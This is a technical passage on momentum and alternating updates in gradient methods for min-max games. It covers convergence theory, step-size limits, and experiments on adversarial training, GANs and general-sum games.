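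At η = 0.01, cutting the error tenfold takes about 2,400 steps without momentum and 1,640 with β = 0.5, which doubles the effective step. Setting η to 0.02 without momentum also doubles the effective step, and it cuts the error tenfold in about 1,280 steps. In a game dominated by rotation, then, raising η works better than using positive momentum to reach the same effective step.

Feng and colleagues also derive a limit on the step size from their equations, for eigenvalues with b larger than a:

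η < [2(1 − β)²/(1 + β)] · a/(b² − a²).

For the one-feature game this gives 0.204 at β = 0 and 0.034 at β = 0.5, close to the exact values. The estimate gets worse as β becomes more negative, because the equations approximate the iteration only when steps are small. At β = −0.5 it gives 0.92 where the exact limit is 0.83, and at β = −0.9 it gives 7.4 where the exact limit is 1.6. The exact limit for this game peaks at 1.83, near β = −0.83, then falls to zero as β approaches −1, because the ellipse becomes too narrow. Their conclusion that a smaller β always allows a wider range of step sizes therefore fails for this game below about β = −0.83.

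The fastest setting is β = −0.82 with η = 1.82, but this is within about half a percent of the limit, which is too close for practical use. Lowering η to 1.7 only raises the number of steps from 23 to 28.

### One step size for many eigenvalues

The one-feature game makes negative momentum look better than it is, because the game's only eigenvalues are a single strongly rotating pair. A larger game has many eigenvalues, and the same η and β must work for all of them.

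Zhang and Wang treat this as a question about polynomials. When F is linear, t steps of any method that builds its moves from past gradients multiply the error component for each eigenvalue λ by a polynomial in λ that has degree at most t and equals 1 at λ = 0. For plain descent-ascent, the polynomial is (1 − ηλ)^t. A method is fast if its polynomial is small at every eigenvalue. If the eigenvalues are known only to lie in some ellipse to the right of zero, the best long-run choice is a shifted and stretched Chebyshev polynomial, from a classical family that stays as small as possible over an interval. Heavy-ball momentum with constant η and β attains the same long-run rate.

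Let the ellipse have centre c on the real axis, half-width u and half-height h, and write S = √(c² + h² − u²). The best settings are

η = 2/(c + S) and β = (c − S)/(c + S),

and each step multiplies the error by (u + h)/(c + S) in the long run. The sign of the best momentum can be read off directly:

- If the ellipse is wider than it is tall, S is less than c and the best β is positive.
- If it is a disc, S equals c and the best β is zero, so plain descent-ascent is optimal.
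- If it is taller than it is wide, S is greater than c and the best β is negative.

The derivation of the stability ellipse explains why the shapes match. If every factor q must have modulus at most r instead of 1, the same steps give a smaller ellipse with half-width r + β/r and half-height r − β/r. Positive momentum makes the ellipse wide, and negative momentum makes it tall. Tuning heavy-ball means finding the scale and shape that fit such an ellipse around the eigenvalues with the smallest possible r.

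In ordinary minimisation, all the eigenvalues are real, so h = 0 and the formulas give the familiar speed-up that replaces κ with √κ. At the opposite extreme, the eigenvalues of the one-feature game lie on a vertical line, with c = 0.1, u = 0 and h = 0.995. Then S = 1, which gives η = 2/1.1 = 1.82 and β = −0.9/1.1 = −0.82, as above.

The rule applies to the proportions of the enclosing ellipse, which can differ from those of the eigenvalues. If the defender has one more weight, with curvature 10 and no coupling to the attacker, the eigenvalues are 10 and 0.1 ± 0.995i. These spread much further along the real axis than along the imaginary one. Even so, the best β is negative, about −0.26, because the ellipse is taller than it is wide. It has to reach the complex pair without containing zero, so its left tip must lie between 0 and 0.1. An ellipse is narrow near its tip, so to extend nearly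 1 above and below the real axis that close to the tip, this one needs a half-height of about 8.6 in the middle, while its half-width is only about 5.

However, the gain is much smaller than before. The best setting takes about 300 steps to cut the error tenfold, compared with 460 for plain descent-ascent. Going further to β = −0.5 halves the largest usable step size, from 0.2 to 0.1, because the step size must stay below 2(1 + β)/10 for the new direction. Sharp curvature anywhere in the network therefore limits negative momentum, as rotation does positive momentum.

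*Accelerating Smooth Games by Manipulating Spectral Shapes* (Azizian, Scieur and colleagues, 2020) shows how much rotation positive momentum can tolerate before it loses its advantage. For thin ellipses around a real interval from μ to L, the speed-up survives as long as the half-height is at most about √(μL). For μ = 1 and L = 100 that is 10, roughly a fifth of the half-width. At that height each step removes about 0.83/√κ of the error, compared with 2/√κ when there is no rotation. For taller ellipses with half-height ε, the fraction falls to about μ/ε, and the advantage is gone by the time ε is comparable to L. Positive momentum is therefore reasonable when each player mostly works on its own problem and the coupling is weak. Whether adversarial training meets these conditions has to be measured.

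### Iteration counts for strongly monotone games

When the eigenvalues are not known in detail, one can use the two constants μ and L from the definition of strong monotonicity. Every eigenvalue has real part at least μ and modulus at most L, so the eigenvalues lie in the right half of a disc with a thin strip cut off along the straight side. This region is about twice as tall as it is wide, so the best momentum for the worst case is negative.

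Zhang and Wang compare three methods by how the number of steps to a given accuracy grows with the condition number κ = L/μ:

| Method, simultaneous updates | Order of steps | With κ = 100, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent-ascent | κ² | 10,000 |
| Negative momentum | κ^1.5 | 1,000 |
| Optimistic method | κ | 100 |

The optimistic method also uses information from one step back, but it stores the previous gradient instead of the previous move. Its update is z(t+1) = z(t) − 2ηF(z(t)) + ηF(z(t−1)), which amounts to extrapolating the next gradient from the last two.

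Zhang and Wang also ran the three methods on a quadratic game with 100 variables per player. Each player's own curvatures were 1, 1/2, 1/3, down to 1/100, and the couplings were random numbers between 0 and 1. With each method's settings chosen by grid search, all three converged. The optimistic method was fastest and plain descent-ascent slowest, which matches the theory.

The κ^1.5 figure for negative momentum is both an upper and a lower bound, so no choice of η and β can improve on it across the whole class. The reason is the ellipse's narrow tip, as in the example with curvature 10. An ellipse around the region must contain the point L and the two corners near μ ± iL, but not zero. Its left tip is therefore less than μ from zero, and the corners are less than μ to the right of the tip. To be about L high so close to its tip, the ellipse needs a half-height of about √κ · L in the middle.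 In the long run, each step removes a fraction of the error roughly equal to the distance from zero to the tip divided by the half-height, which is at most about μ/(√κ · L) = κ^−1.5.

Plain descent-ascent has to use a circle, which fits even less well. The circle needs a radius of about κL to reach both corners and still avoid zero, so the fraction drops to κ^−2.

Zhang and Wang's proof uses a triangle inside the region, with vertices at L and the two corners, and a slightly larger rectangle that contains the region. Heavy-ball needs on the order of κ^1.5 steps even when tuned for the triangle alone, so it cannot do better on the full region. With suitable tuning, it needs no more than that order on the rectangle, so the bound is tight.

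The bound comes from using heavy-ball with simultaneous updates, not from the games themselves. Azizian and colleagues showed that methods that build their steps from past gradients need at least order κ steps in the worst case, and that the optimistic method achieves this. The limit is of order κ because a disc from μ to L fits inside the region, and on a disc no such method beats the plain gradient method, whose error shrinks by a factor of (L − μ)/(L + μ) per step. Shugart and colleagues proved that negative momentum can also reach order κ if the players take turns.

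Zhang and Wang's rate is local because it rests on the linearised game. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Analysis of First-Order Methods for Smooth Games*, found that it also holds from any starting point when F is strongly monotone. They searched for an energy function, quadratic in the last two points, that shrinks at every step for every F the assumptions allow. For plain descent-ascent they solved this problem by hand, and the best step is η = μ/L². For negative momentum they solved it numerically over a range of condition numbers κ, and the number of steps needed grew as κ^1.5. The best settings were close to η = 1/(L√κ) and β = 1/√κ − 1, which give η = 0.1/L and β = −0.9 for κ = 100.

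Minibatch noise removes much of the gain in speed. Zhang and colleagues modelled minibatch training with random gradients whose average squared length is at most a fixed multiple of the true gradient's squared length, so the noise vanishes at the equilibrium. Under this model, negative momentum and the optimistic method need on the order of κ² steps, as plain descent-ascent does with or without noise. With enough noise, their analysis cannot show that any method with one step of memory and one gradient per minibatch is faster than plain descent-ascent. A method that computes two gradients on each minibatch regains its advantage. Noise in real training usually does not vanish at the solution, so the model if anything understates its effect, and the κ^1.5 figure looks optimistic for minibatch training.

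These counts are also worst cases over a class of games that excludes the one-feature game, where κ is infinite. If the eigenvalues are available, the formula for η_max is more informative than κ.

### Starting far away, or with the wrong Jacobian

A setting that passes the eigenvalue test converges if it starts close enough to the equilibrium, but the test doesn't show how close that is. This limitation matters for heavy-ball momentum even in ordinary minimisation, where the gradient field has no rotation. In *Provable non-accelerations of the heavy-ball method*, Goujaud, Taylor and Dieuleveut (2023) showed that, for losses with given smoothness and strong-convexity constants, every choice of η and β either gives no accelerated rate on quadratic losses or fails to converge on some strongly convex loss from some starting point. In their examples of non-convergence, the iterates cycle through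 the same few points.

Any setting that is fast on all the quadratics passes the local test at the minimum of such a loss, so a run with that setting would converge if it started close enough. Small disturbances do not remove the cycles. Goujaud and colleagues used losses with two variables, which left open whether one variable is enough. Fotopoulos, Helcig and colleagues (2026) proved in *Non-Acceleration of the Heavy-Ball Method in 1D* that heavy-ball also fails to accelerate over strongly convex losses of one variable, and they enlarged the known set of η and β that can produce cycles.

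A minimisation problem is a game in which one player has nothing to choose, so these examples carry over to games. If a training run cycles, the step size may be above η_max, or it may be well below η_max and the run may have started too far from the equilibrium. Restarting nearer the suspected equilibrium, with the same η and β, can distinguish the two cases. Strong monotonicity does not rule out such cycles for positive momentum, because the gradient of a strongly convex loss is strongly monotone. The global guarantee of Zhang and colleagues is for negative momentum with settings close to the ones they found.

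The other difficulty is that λ belongs to the Jacobian at the equilibrium, which is the point the run is trying to find. The Jacobian at the current point may be quite different. Even a good estimate leaves a problem, because η_max is very sensitive to the smaller part of the eigenvalue. When b is much larger than a, the limit is close to

2a(1 − β)²/[b²(1 + β)],

which is proportional to a. Halving the ridge penalty in the one-feature game from 0.2 to 0.1 hardly changes the speed of rotation, but it halves a and so halves the limit at β = 0 from 0.2 to 0.1. A run that someone tuned to η = 0.15 under the old penalty would then spiral outward.

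For plain descent-ascent with a single pair of eigenvalues, the fastest step is a/(a² + b²), which is half of η_max. The method therefore still converges if someone aiming for that step overestimates a by nearly a factor of two.

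## Updating the players in turn, with negative momentum

The limits in the previous section assume that both players respond to the same previous point. With alternating updates, the defender moves first and the attacker responds to the new weights. In code, the only difference is when each gradient is computed, but this can determine whether a run converges.

The effect is clearest in the bilinear game f(x, y) = xy, where one player chooses x to lower the product and the other chooses y to raise it. Neither player has curvature of its own, so only the update rule can bring the pair to the equilibrium at (0, 0). (This is the one-feature game without its ridge penalty, with x = w and y = −(0.2 + δ).)

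### The bilinear game

The alternating heavy-ball updates are

x(t+1) = x(t) − ηy(t) + β(x(t) − x(t−1))

y(t+1) = y(t) + ηx(t+1) + β(y(t) − y(t−1)).

Simultaneous updates have x(t) instead of x(t+1) in the second line. As before, look for solutions in which every step multiplies both variables by the same factor q, so that x(t) = Xq^t and y(t) = Yq^t. Substituting these and dividing by q^(t−1) gives

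(q − 1)(q − β)X = −ηqY and (q − 1)(q − β)Y = ηq²X.

Multiplying the two equations and cancelling XY leaves

(q − 1)²(q − β)² + η²q³ = 0.

For simultaneous updates, the last term is η²q². Gidel and colleagues derived both equations. The extra power of q in the equation for alternating updates accounts for all the differences that follow.

Without momentum, the alternating equation reduces to q² − (2 − η²)q + 1 = 0, apart from two roots at zero. The other two roots multiply to 1, and for η below 2 they are a complex pair, so both have modulus 1. The run therefore cycles on the ellipse where x² + y² − ηxy keeps its starting value. Simultaneous updates without momentum multiply the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + η² at every step, so the run spirals outward. A move computed from the other player's old position has a slight outward error, while one computed from the new position has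 an inward error. Alternating updates use both kinds of move, and the errors cancel over a full turn.

To see what momentum does, write q = 1 + ε and solve for ε in powers of η. The first-order part is ±iη/(1 − β), which is pure rotation. The second-order part determines whether the pair moves inward or outward. For small steps, each update multiplies the distance by about

1 + η²β/(1 − β)³ with alternating updates, and

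1 + η²(1 + β)/(2(1 − β)³) with simultaneous updates.

The first expression is below 1 exactly when β is negative, and the second is above 1 for every β between −1 and 1. Therefore, of these combinations, only alternation with negative momentum converges, which is the main theoretical result of Gidel and colleagues.

Let s = η/(1 − β) be the effective step. With simultaneous updates, the outward drift is ½s²(1 + β)/(1 − β). Updating the players in turn subtracts ½s² from this drift for every β, which cancels it exactly at β = 0 but only lowers it from 9.5s² to 9s² at β = 0.9.

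The table gives the exact long-run change in distance per step for η = 0.2.

| Momentum β | Simultaneous | Alternating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% further away | 9.2% further away |
| 0 | 2.0% further away | No change |
| −0.5 | 0.3% further away | 0.6% closer |

At 0.6% per step, cutting the distance tenfold takes about 390 steps.

Larger steps are possible, and a short calculation gives the exact limit. Dividing the alternating equation by q³ turns it into

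[(q − 1)²/q] · (1 − β/q)² = −η².

If q has modulus 1, the term in square brackets is a negative real number, so 1 − β/q must be real. When β is not zero, this leaves only q = −1, which happens at η = 2(1 + β). For negative momentum, the run therefore converges for every η between zero and 2(1 + β). For positive momentum, two factors already have modulus above 1 when the steps are small. Only one factor passes through −1 as η grows, so at least one always has modulus above 1 and the run diverges. Gidel and colleagues found the same region numerically and left the divergence under positive momentum as a conjecture.

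In a bilinear game with many variables, the payoff is xᵀAy for some matrix A, and the same equation holds for each singular value σ of A, with ησ in place of η. Each σ measures the coupling along one pair of directions. The largest σ limits the step size, and the smallest determines how fast the whole game converges. At small step sizes, the convergence speed is proportional to σ², so a pair of directions with a tenth of the coupling converges about a hundred times more slowly.

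It is enough for one player to use negative momentum. Gidel and colleagues proved convergence with β = −1/2 for one player and zero for the other, as long as η is at most 1 divided by the largest singular value. For small steps this shrinks the squared distance by about 2η²σ²/9 per step. (Their theorem has 1/4 in place of 2/9, which is slightly too fast.)

### Back to the one-feature game

Once the ridge penalty is back, alternation works even without momentum. With β = 0 the factors satisfy

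q² − (2 − ηρ − η²)q + 1 − ηρ = 0,

and while they are complex, both have modulus √(1 − ηρ). For ρ = 0.2 the largest stable step is about 1.81, compared with 0.2 for simultaneous updates. At η = 1, cutting the error tenfold takes about 21 steps. Simultaneous updates needed β = −0.82 and a step size within half a percent of the limit to get close to that. With β = −0.2 as well, alternation takes about 9 steps.

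Switching to alternating updates while keeping the usual β = 0.9 raises the largest stable step by only about 5%, because nearly all of the drift comes from the momentum. Lowering β as well allows larger steps.

Alternating updates require more computation per step. With simultaneous updates, one pass through the network can supply both players' gradients, which is how "free" adversarial training saves computation. With alternating updates, the attacker's gradient has to come from a second pass with the new weights. A fair comparison should therefore count each alternating step as about two simultaneous steps. Which player goes first does not affect the long-run speed, because the sequence of moves is the same after the first one.

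### A guarantee from any starting point

These calculations assume that the gradients are linear in x and y. For other losses they hold only near an equilibrium, and further away heavy-ball can cycle even in ordinary minimisation. Until 2026, nobody had proved that negative momentum converges from every starting point on general convex-concave losses, which are convex in one player's variables and concave in the other's.

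Shugart and colleagues proved it for alternating updates with η = 1/(5L) and β = −1/2, where L is the smoothness constant of the loss. They give two bounds. For any L-smooth convex-concave loss with an equilibrium z*, the average squared gradient over the first T steps satisfies

(1/T) Σ ‖∇f(z(t))‖² ≤ 12‖z(0) − z*‖² / (η²T).

If the loss is also μ-strongly convex in x and μ-strongly concave in y, then

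‖z(T) − z*‖² ≤ 6(1 − ημ)^T ‖z(0) − z*‖².

Since ημ = 1/(5κ), the second bound means that on the order of κ log(1/ε) steps are enough to reduce the squared distance to a fraction ε of its starting value. This linear dependence on κ matches the lower bound for gradient methods.

As long as δ stays within its budget, the first bound covers the one-feature game, which theorems based on strong monotonicity do not. L is about 1.105 there, so η is about 0.18. Starting from w = 0 and δ = 0, the bound on the average squared gradient is about 14.6/T. The squared gradient at the start is only 0.04, so the bound is not useful for the first 366 steps. The run converges much faster than the bound guarantees, and with these settings its distance to the equilibrium eventually shrinks by about 1.7% per step.

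### The energy argument

Both bounds come from a Lyapunov function, a kind of energy that falls at every step. The distance to the equilibrium would not do, because it can rise and fall along the way even when the run is converging. Shugart and colleagues use an energy that also depends on each player's current gradient and last move. Its largest terms are 120 times the squared distance, 40 times the squared last move and −80 times the product of the two. If the loss is scaled so that L = 1, the energy E satisfies

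(1 − μ/5)E(t) − E(t+1) ≥ (1 − μ)‖∇f(z(t))‖².

When μ = 0, every step lowers the energy by at least the squared gradient. The energy starts at no more than 300 times the squared starting distance and is never negative, so the squared gradients over the entire run sum to at most that amount. Dividing by T gives the first bound. The gradient must also tend to zero, so the run cannot cycle indefinitely. When μ is positive, the same inequality shows that each step multiplies the energy by at most 1 − μ/5, which gives the second bound.

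Shugart and colleagues searched for the energy with semidefinite programming, a method of numerical optimisation over matrices, and then proved the inequality exactly with computer algebra. Earlier analyses of negative momentum used only the monotonicity of F, which does not distinguish between the players, so those analyses could not use the order of the moves. The new proof uses convexity in x and concavity in y separately, and compares points that never occur in the run, such as the old x paired with the new y. It therefore needs a single loss that one player lowers and the other raises, and strong monotonicity of F is not enough.

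The older lower bound of order κ^1.5 is consistent with this result because it applies to simultaneous heavy-ball. In that method, the factor q for each component of the error depends only on η, β and one eigenvalue of the Jacobian. With alternating updates, the second player's gradient is evaluated after the first player's move, so the eigenvalues of the Jacobian alone do not determine the factors. The bound is derived from an ellipse that must enclose those eigenvalues, so the derivation does not apply here.

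A small game with κ = 100 makes the difference concrete. Shugart and colleagues use

f(x, y) = (μ/2)x² + √(1 − μ²)xy − (μ/2)y²

with μ = 0.01 and L = 1. They compare their settings with η = 0.1 and β = −0.9, the values that the earlier analysis suggests for simultaneous updates. The table adds the two methods without momentum, to separate the effect of turn-taking from that of momentum. The step counts follow from the factors q.

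| Updates | β | η | Steps to cut the error tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 0 | 0.01 (the best choice) | 46,000 |
| Simultaneous | −0.9 | 0.1 | 5,100 |
| Alternating | 0 | 0.2 | 1,150 |
| Alternating | −0.5 | 0.2 | 315 |

Even if each alternating step counts double, the last row is about eight times cheaper than the second.

The theorem guarantees only a first tenfold reduction within about 3,200 steps and each further one within 2,300. This bound has to be looser because it also covers games with the same μ and no coupling, where the same settings take about 1,730 steps.

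The last three of the four rows use settings meant for a broad class of games. With η and β tuned to this game alone, simultaneous updates take about 230 steps at β = −0.9802 and η = 1.98, but they stop converging if β is rounded to −0.98. Alternating updates take about 15 steps at β = −0.2 and η = 1. Alternation therefore has an advantage here, but its size depends heavily on how much each method is tuned. Shugart and colleagues did not try to find the best constants, so 1/(5L) is better treated as a safe starting value than as a recommendation.

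Three gaps matter for adversarial training:

- **Constraints.** The theorems let both players move anywhere, whereas an attack budget cuts the perturbation back when it steps outside. Nothing in the proof covers that cut.
- **Noise.** The proof needs exact gradients. Minibatch gradients keep fluctuating even at the equilibrium, which can push the energy back up.
- **The final point.** Without strong convexity and concavity, the bound is on an average over the run. It guarantees that some point among the first T has a small gradient, but it gives no rate for the last one, which is usually the one that people keep.

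### Why the small-step formulas hold more widely

A classifier's loss is not convex in its weights, so the global theorems do not apply to it. Feng and colleagues instead closely approximate the heavy-ball steps with a continuous flow, which shows what momentum and the order of the players' updates add to the game.

In their model, simultaneous heavy-ball behaves like ordinary descent and ascent with infinitely small steps on a modified loss,

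G = f/(1 − β) + k(‖∇ₓf‖² − ‖∇ᵧf‖²), where k = η(1 + β)/(4(1 − β)³).

Here ∇ₓf and ∇ᵧf are the gradients in x and y. With alternating updates, x still descends on G, but y ascends on

G − η‖∇ₓf‖²/(2(1 − β)²).

After a short initial period, this model's error per step is of order η³. This accuracy is necessary because a model with an error of order η² per step predicts that simultaneous updates cycle on the bilinear game, when they actually diverge.

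The model gives the same growth factors as the characteristic equations. For f = xy, the correction in G is k(y² − x²). The x-player lowers this term and the y-player raises it by moving away from zero, so both drift outward at rate 2k. One step lasts for a time η, so simultaneous updates give growth of η²(1 + β)/(2(1 − β)³) per step. The extra term for alternating updates pulls y back towards zero at rate η/(1 − β)². It acts on only one variable, so rotation spreads it over both and halves its effect. Subtracting this halved effect over one step leaves growth of η²β/(1 − β)³ for alternating updates.

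Feng and colleagues analyse games with some curvature under two conditions. The first, strong coupling, requires every eigenvalue a ± ib of the Jacobian at the equilibrium to have b larger than a, so that rotation outweighs the pull. The second requires that no rotating mode lies entirely in directions without curvature. The bilinear game fails the second condition because it has no curvature, but the one-feature game meets it because the rotation keeps passing through w. This condition also holds with probability one if the coupling is drawn at random and at least one player has some curvature. Under both conditions, simultaneous heavy-ball converges locally for small enough steps, so its failure on the bilinear game is an exceptional case.

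The drift formula in the previous section reconciles the two findings about momentum with simultaneous updates. At a fixed η, positive momentum lengthens the effective step, which gives the best local rate while steps are small. Negative momentum shortens the effective step and weakens the drift, so η can be larger. The best β changes from positive to negative when η reaches a quarter of the largest step that is stable without momentum.

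In the one-feature game, alternating the updates also raises the largest η at which a slightly positive β helps, from 0.05 to about 0.1. But the stable range without momentum now extends to η = 1.81, so positive momentum helps only in a small part of that range, where taking larger steps would help more.

Feng and colleagues also proved that alternation speeds up local convergence when the steps and the players' own curvatures are both small. The gain in each step is about η²σ²/(2(1 − β)²), where σ is again a singular value of the coupling. (The published theorem has twice this amount, because its proof drops a factor of one half.)

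They tested these predictions by running the actual discrete updates on random quadratic games in which half of each player's curvatures were zero. With 20 variables per player and step sizes from 0.03 to 0.16, lower momentum kept the runs stable at larger steps. At step sizes between 0.003 and 0.008, the fastest runs had positive momentum. In separate tests on three games with 1,000 dimensions, η = 0.001 and β = 0.2, alternating updates converged faster than simultaneous updates, which diverged in two of the games.

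Alternation is not always faster, though. Feng and colleagues give the example

f(x, y) = 2.537x² − 0.0003y² + 0.801xy

with η = 0.4 and β = 0.2, where simultaneous updates win. The first player's curvature is much larger than the coupling, so the game does not meet the strong-coupling condition. A defender with a few very sharply curved directions could be in a similar position.

### Momentum and the size of the gradients

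The modified loss also helps describe the route a run takes through the loss surface. Earlier work had found that in ordinary minimisation, heavy-ball momentum steers the run towards regions with small gradients, and that larger momentum does so more strongly. Feng and colleagues argue that the opposite happens in strongly coupled games.

With simultaneous updates, the x-player's correction lowers ‖∇ₓf‖², but the y-player's correction raises it. Both have the same coefficient k. The first depends on the x-player's own curvature and the second on the coupling between the players, so under strong coupling the second outweighs the first and the gradients grow. Lowering β reduces k and weakens this effect.

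With alternating updates, the coefficient in the y-player's equation changes to η(3β − 1)/(4(1 − β)³). This is negative for β below 1/3, so the y-player now helps lower the x-player's gradient. At β = 0.9 the coefficient is still positive, another sign that alternation achieves little at high momentum.

This argument about which term is larger is qualitative, and Feng and colleagues support it with experiments instead of a theorem. On two test functions with one variable per player, lowering the momentum reduced the average squared gradient along the path, and alternating the updates reduced it further. Heavy-ball settles into a limit cycle on one of these functions, so a run can have a lower average squared gradient than other runs and still never reach the equilibrium. A falling gradient norm is therefore weak evidence of convergence unless it falls to zero.

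### Experiments with neural networks

The evidence from neural networks comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains a generator, which produces images, against a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real ones. *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (2025) points out that alternating updates are a natural choice for GANs because each network adjusts to the other's output. Gidel and colleagues became interested in negative momentum after noticing that the values of β in successful GAN papers had been falling, in some cases to zero.

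The paper's simplest network experiment trained a GAN on points from eight small clusters arranged around a circle. Many GANs learn to produce only a few of the clusters. Both networks had four hidden layers of 256 units, and training ran for 100,000 alternating steps with a learning rate of 0.01. The generator had no momentum, and the discriminator's momentum β was −0.5, 0 or 0.5. The negative value gave considerably better samples than the other two.

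Gidel and colleagues then trained residual networks on two standard small-image datasets, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. They fixed the generator's momentum at 0.5 and its step size at 0.0001, and varied the discriminator's over a grid. Negative momentum in the discriminator generally gave better images. On CIFAR-10 it also gave higher inception scores, which measure how recognisable and varied the generated images are.

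Both experiments changed only the discriminator's momentum, so negative momentum may have helped by slowing the discriminator down. At a fixed learning rate, β = −0.5 shortens the effective step by a third, and β = 0.5 doubles it. Gidel and colleagues suggest this explanation, in which a slower discriminator gives the generator more useful gradients. The cluster experiment used a single learning rate, so it cannot separate this effect from the damping of rotation. The image experiments also varied the step size, which makes them stronger evidence, although only one result is reported for each setting.

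The GAN experiments of Feng and colleagues largely avoid this problem because they used Adam, which multiplies each new gradient by 1 − β before adding it to the running average. Changing β therefore leaves the effective step roughly the same. They trained 32-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 with a learning rate of 0.0002 and updated each network once per iteration. Lower momentum, including negative values, gave smaller average gradients and better images by two standard measures. Alternating updates also gave smaller average gradients and better images than simultaneous ones. A smaller experiment on handwritten digits, with β from −0.5 to 0.6, gave the same ordering of average gradients.

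This agrees with the formulas, where lowering β at a fixed effective step always reduces the drift, but it does not confirm them, because Adam also rescales every coordinate of the gradient, which the heavy-ball analysis leaves out. Better images do not prove convergence either, since a GAN can produce good samples while its weights are still circling.

None of these experiments trained a classifier against an attacker. Gidel and colleagues chose the saturating GAN loss, which makes the game zero-sum but is notoriously hard to train with. Most people give the generator a different loss, so their game is not zero-sum.

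## When attacker and defender minimise different losses

Adversarial training aims for a low classification error, which is the share of examples that the classifier gets wrong. Gradient methods cannot use this error as a loss because it is flat almost everywhere and jumps wherever a predicted label changes. In the usual zero-sum form, the two players therefore share a smooth surrogate loss, most often cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label.

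### Why the attacker needs its own loss

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that substituting cross-entropy for classification error is safe for the defender but not for the attacker. With suitable scaling, cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error, so a defender that makes cross-entropy small also makes the error small. But an attacker that raises cross-entropy may leave the error at zero.

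Suppose a classifier has ten classes and the attacker can choose between two perturbations. The first gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one rival 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. The second gives the correct class 0.49 and a single rival 0.51. Cross-entropy is 2.21 for the first and 0.71 for the second, so an attacker that maximises cross-entropy picks the first, and the classifier still gets the label right.

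Robey and colleagues give the attacker a different objective, the margin, which is the network's score for a wrong class minus its score for the correct one. If the largest margin over all wrong classes and all allowed perturbations is positive, the perturbation that attains it fools the classifier. If it is not, no perturbation within the budget does. The two players then solve

defender: minimise over θ the average of L(θ, x + δ*, y)

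attacker: choose δ* in S, and a wrong class j, to maximise f_j(x + δ*) − f_y(x + δ*),

where f_j is the network's score for class j. The losses no longer add up to zero, so the game is general-sum.

With only two classes, the same perturbation of a single example maximises both the margin M and the cross-entropy, because cross-entropy is then log(1 + e^M), which increases with M. The one-feature game has two classes, so it cannot show the problem.

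The algorithm, BETA (short for "best targeted attack"), runs a separate gradient ascent on the margin for each wrong class, pulls the perturbation back into the budget after every step, and keeps the perturbation with the largest margin. The defender then takes an ordinary cross-entropy step on the perturbed example. With ten classes, BETA runs nine attacks per example instead of one.

Robey and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel. The table shows test accuracy in per cent, first for the best checkpoint, then for the last. Adaptive PGD is a stronger version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

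| Attack used in training | No attack | 40-step PGD | Adaptive PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7, then 83.2 | 45.9, then 39.5 | 44.4, then 42.6 |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4, then 85.3 | 45.2, then 45.0 | 44.3, then 44.1 |

The drop from 45.9 to 39.5 is robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack peaks just after the first cut in the learning rate and then falls. BETA training almost removes it. The two methods' best checkpoints are about equally robust, so anyone who already stops training early gains little from BETA. Robey and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to the new objective, but BETA also makes nine attempts on each example, and this comparison does not separate the two changes.

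BETA can also test trained models. On nine published robust classifiers, 30 steps of BETA gave accuracies within 0.17 percentage points of those from AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks that ran for 100 steps with five restarts. AutoAttack was slightly stronger on all nine.

### What changes for momentum

BETA restarts its attack on every minibatch, so only the defender has momentum. But the defender is no longer minimising a single function. In the zero-sum version, the perturbation maximises the defender's loss, so a slight shift in the perturbation hardly changes that loss, and the defender can treat the perturbation as fixed. In BETA, the perturbation maximises the margin instead, so when a change in the weights shifts the perturbation, that shift also changes the cross-entropy. The defender's gradient omits this effect. With two or more weights, the updates can then rotate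 even though the attacker keeps no state between minibatches.

With a persistent attacker, the difference appears in the game Jacobian. In a zero-sum game the two coupling terms are equal and opposite, but in a general-sum game they are independent. Suppose each player has one variable, with curvatures p and q and couplings c and d. The eigenvalues are

(p + q)/2 ± √((p − q)²/4 + cd).

Couplings of opposite sign can cause rotation, as before. Couplings of the same sign cannot, but they push the players away from the equilibrium if cd is larger than pq.

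The stability ellipse for simultaneous updates still applies, because it depends only on the eigenvalues. The global theorem of Shugart and colleagues covers only zero-sum games, so it cannot be used here. Guarantees for separate losses come mostly from control theory, where the players are typically firms, power stations or vehicles, each with its own objective.

### A heavy-ball theorem for separate losses

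*Geometric Convergence of Distributed Heavy-Ball Nash Equilibrium Algorithm over Time-Varying Digraphs* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Nedić, 2023) studies players that see each other's choices only through a communication network. Each player keeps an estimate of everyone's choices. At every step it averages the estimates it receives, takes a gradient step on its own loss at the averaged point, and adds β times its last move, where β is never negative.

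The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The pseudo-gradient F is strongly monotone with constant μ.
- Each player's gradient changes by at most L₁ per unit of change in its own choice, and by at most L₂ per unit of change in the others' choices. L₂ is therefore the coupling. Let L = √(L₁² + L₂²).
- At every step, information can travel between any two players, and the averaging weights in use stay above a fixed positive number.
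- Players can choose any values, with no limits such as an attack budget.

Each player in the network has a share of influence over the common estimate, and the shares add up to 1. The constant σ is a lower bound on every share, and φ is an upper bound on 1 divided by the square root of any share. The constant c, which is less than 1, is an upper bound on the fraction of the players' disagreement that remains after a round of averaging.

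The main requirement is

σμ > √2·L₂.

Players may use different step sizes, from η_min to η_max, as long as η_min/η_max is above √2·L₂/(σμ). Let g = σμ·η_min/η_max − √2·L₂, which is what remains of the curvature after subtracting the coupling. The largest momentum must satisfy

β < g(1 − c) / [(2 − c)(g + L)],

and η_max must not exceed any of 2/(L₁ + μ), (1 − c)/(Lc) and

[g(1 − c) − β(2 − c)(g + L)] / [√2·Lc(1 + β(φ − c)) + βcg(φ − 1) + cg].

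Under these conditions, the distance to the equilibrium shrinks geometrically. The step-size bound falls to zero as β approaches its limit, so training with β near that limit needs tiny steps.

With two players, the shares of influence add up to 1, so the smaller is at most 1/2 and σ ≤ 1/2. The main requirement then becomes μ > 2√2·L₂, so the curvature must be more than about 2.8 times the coupling. The momentum range is also very narrow, because g is below L/2 and c is at least 0.707, so the theorem never allows β above 0.08.

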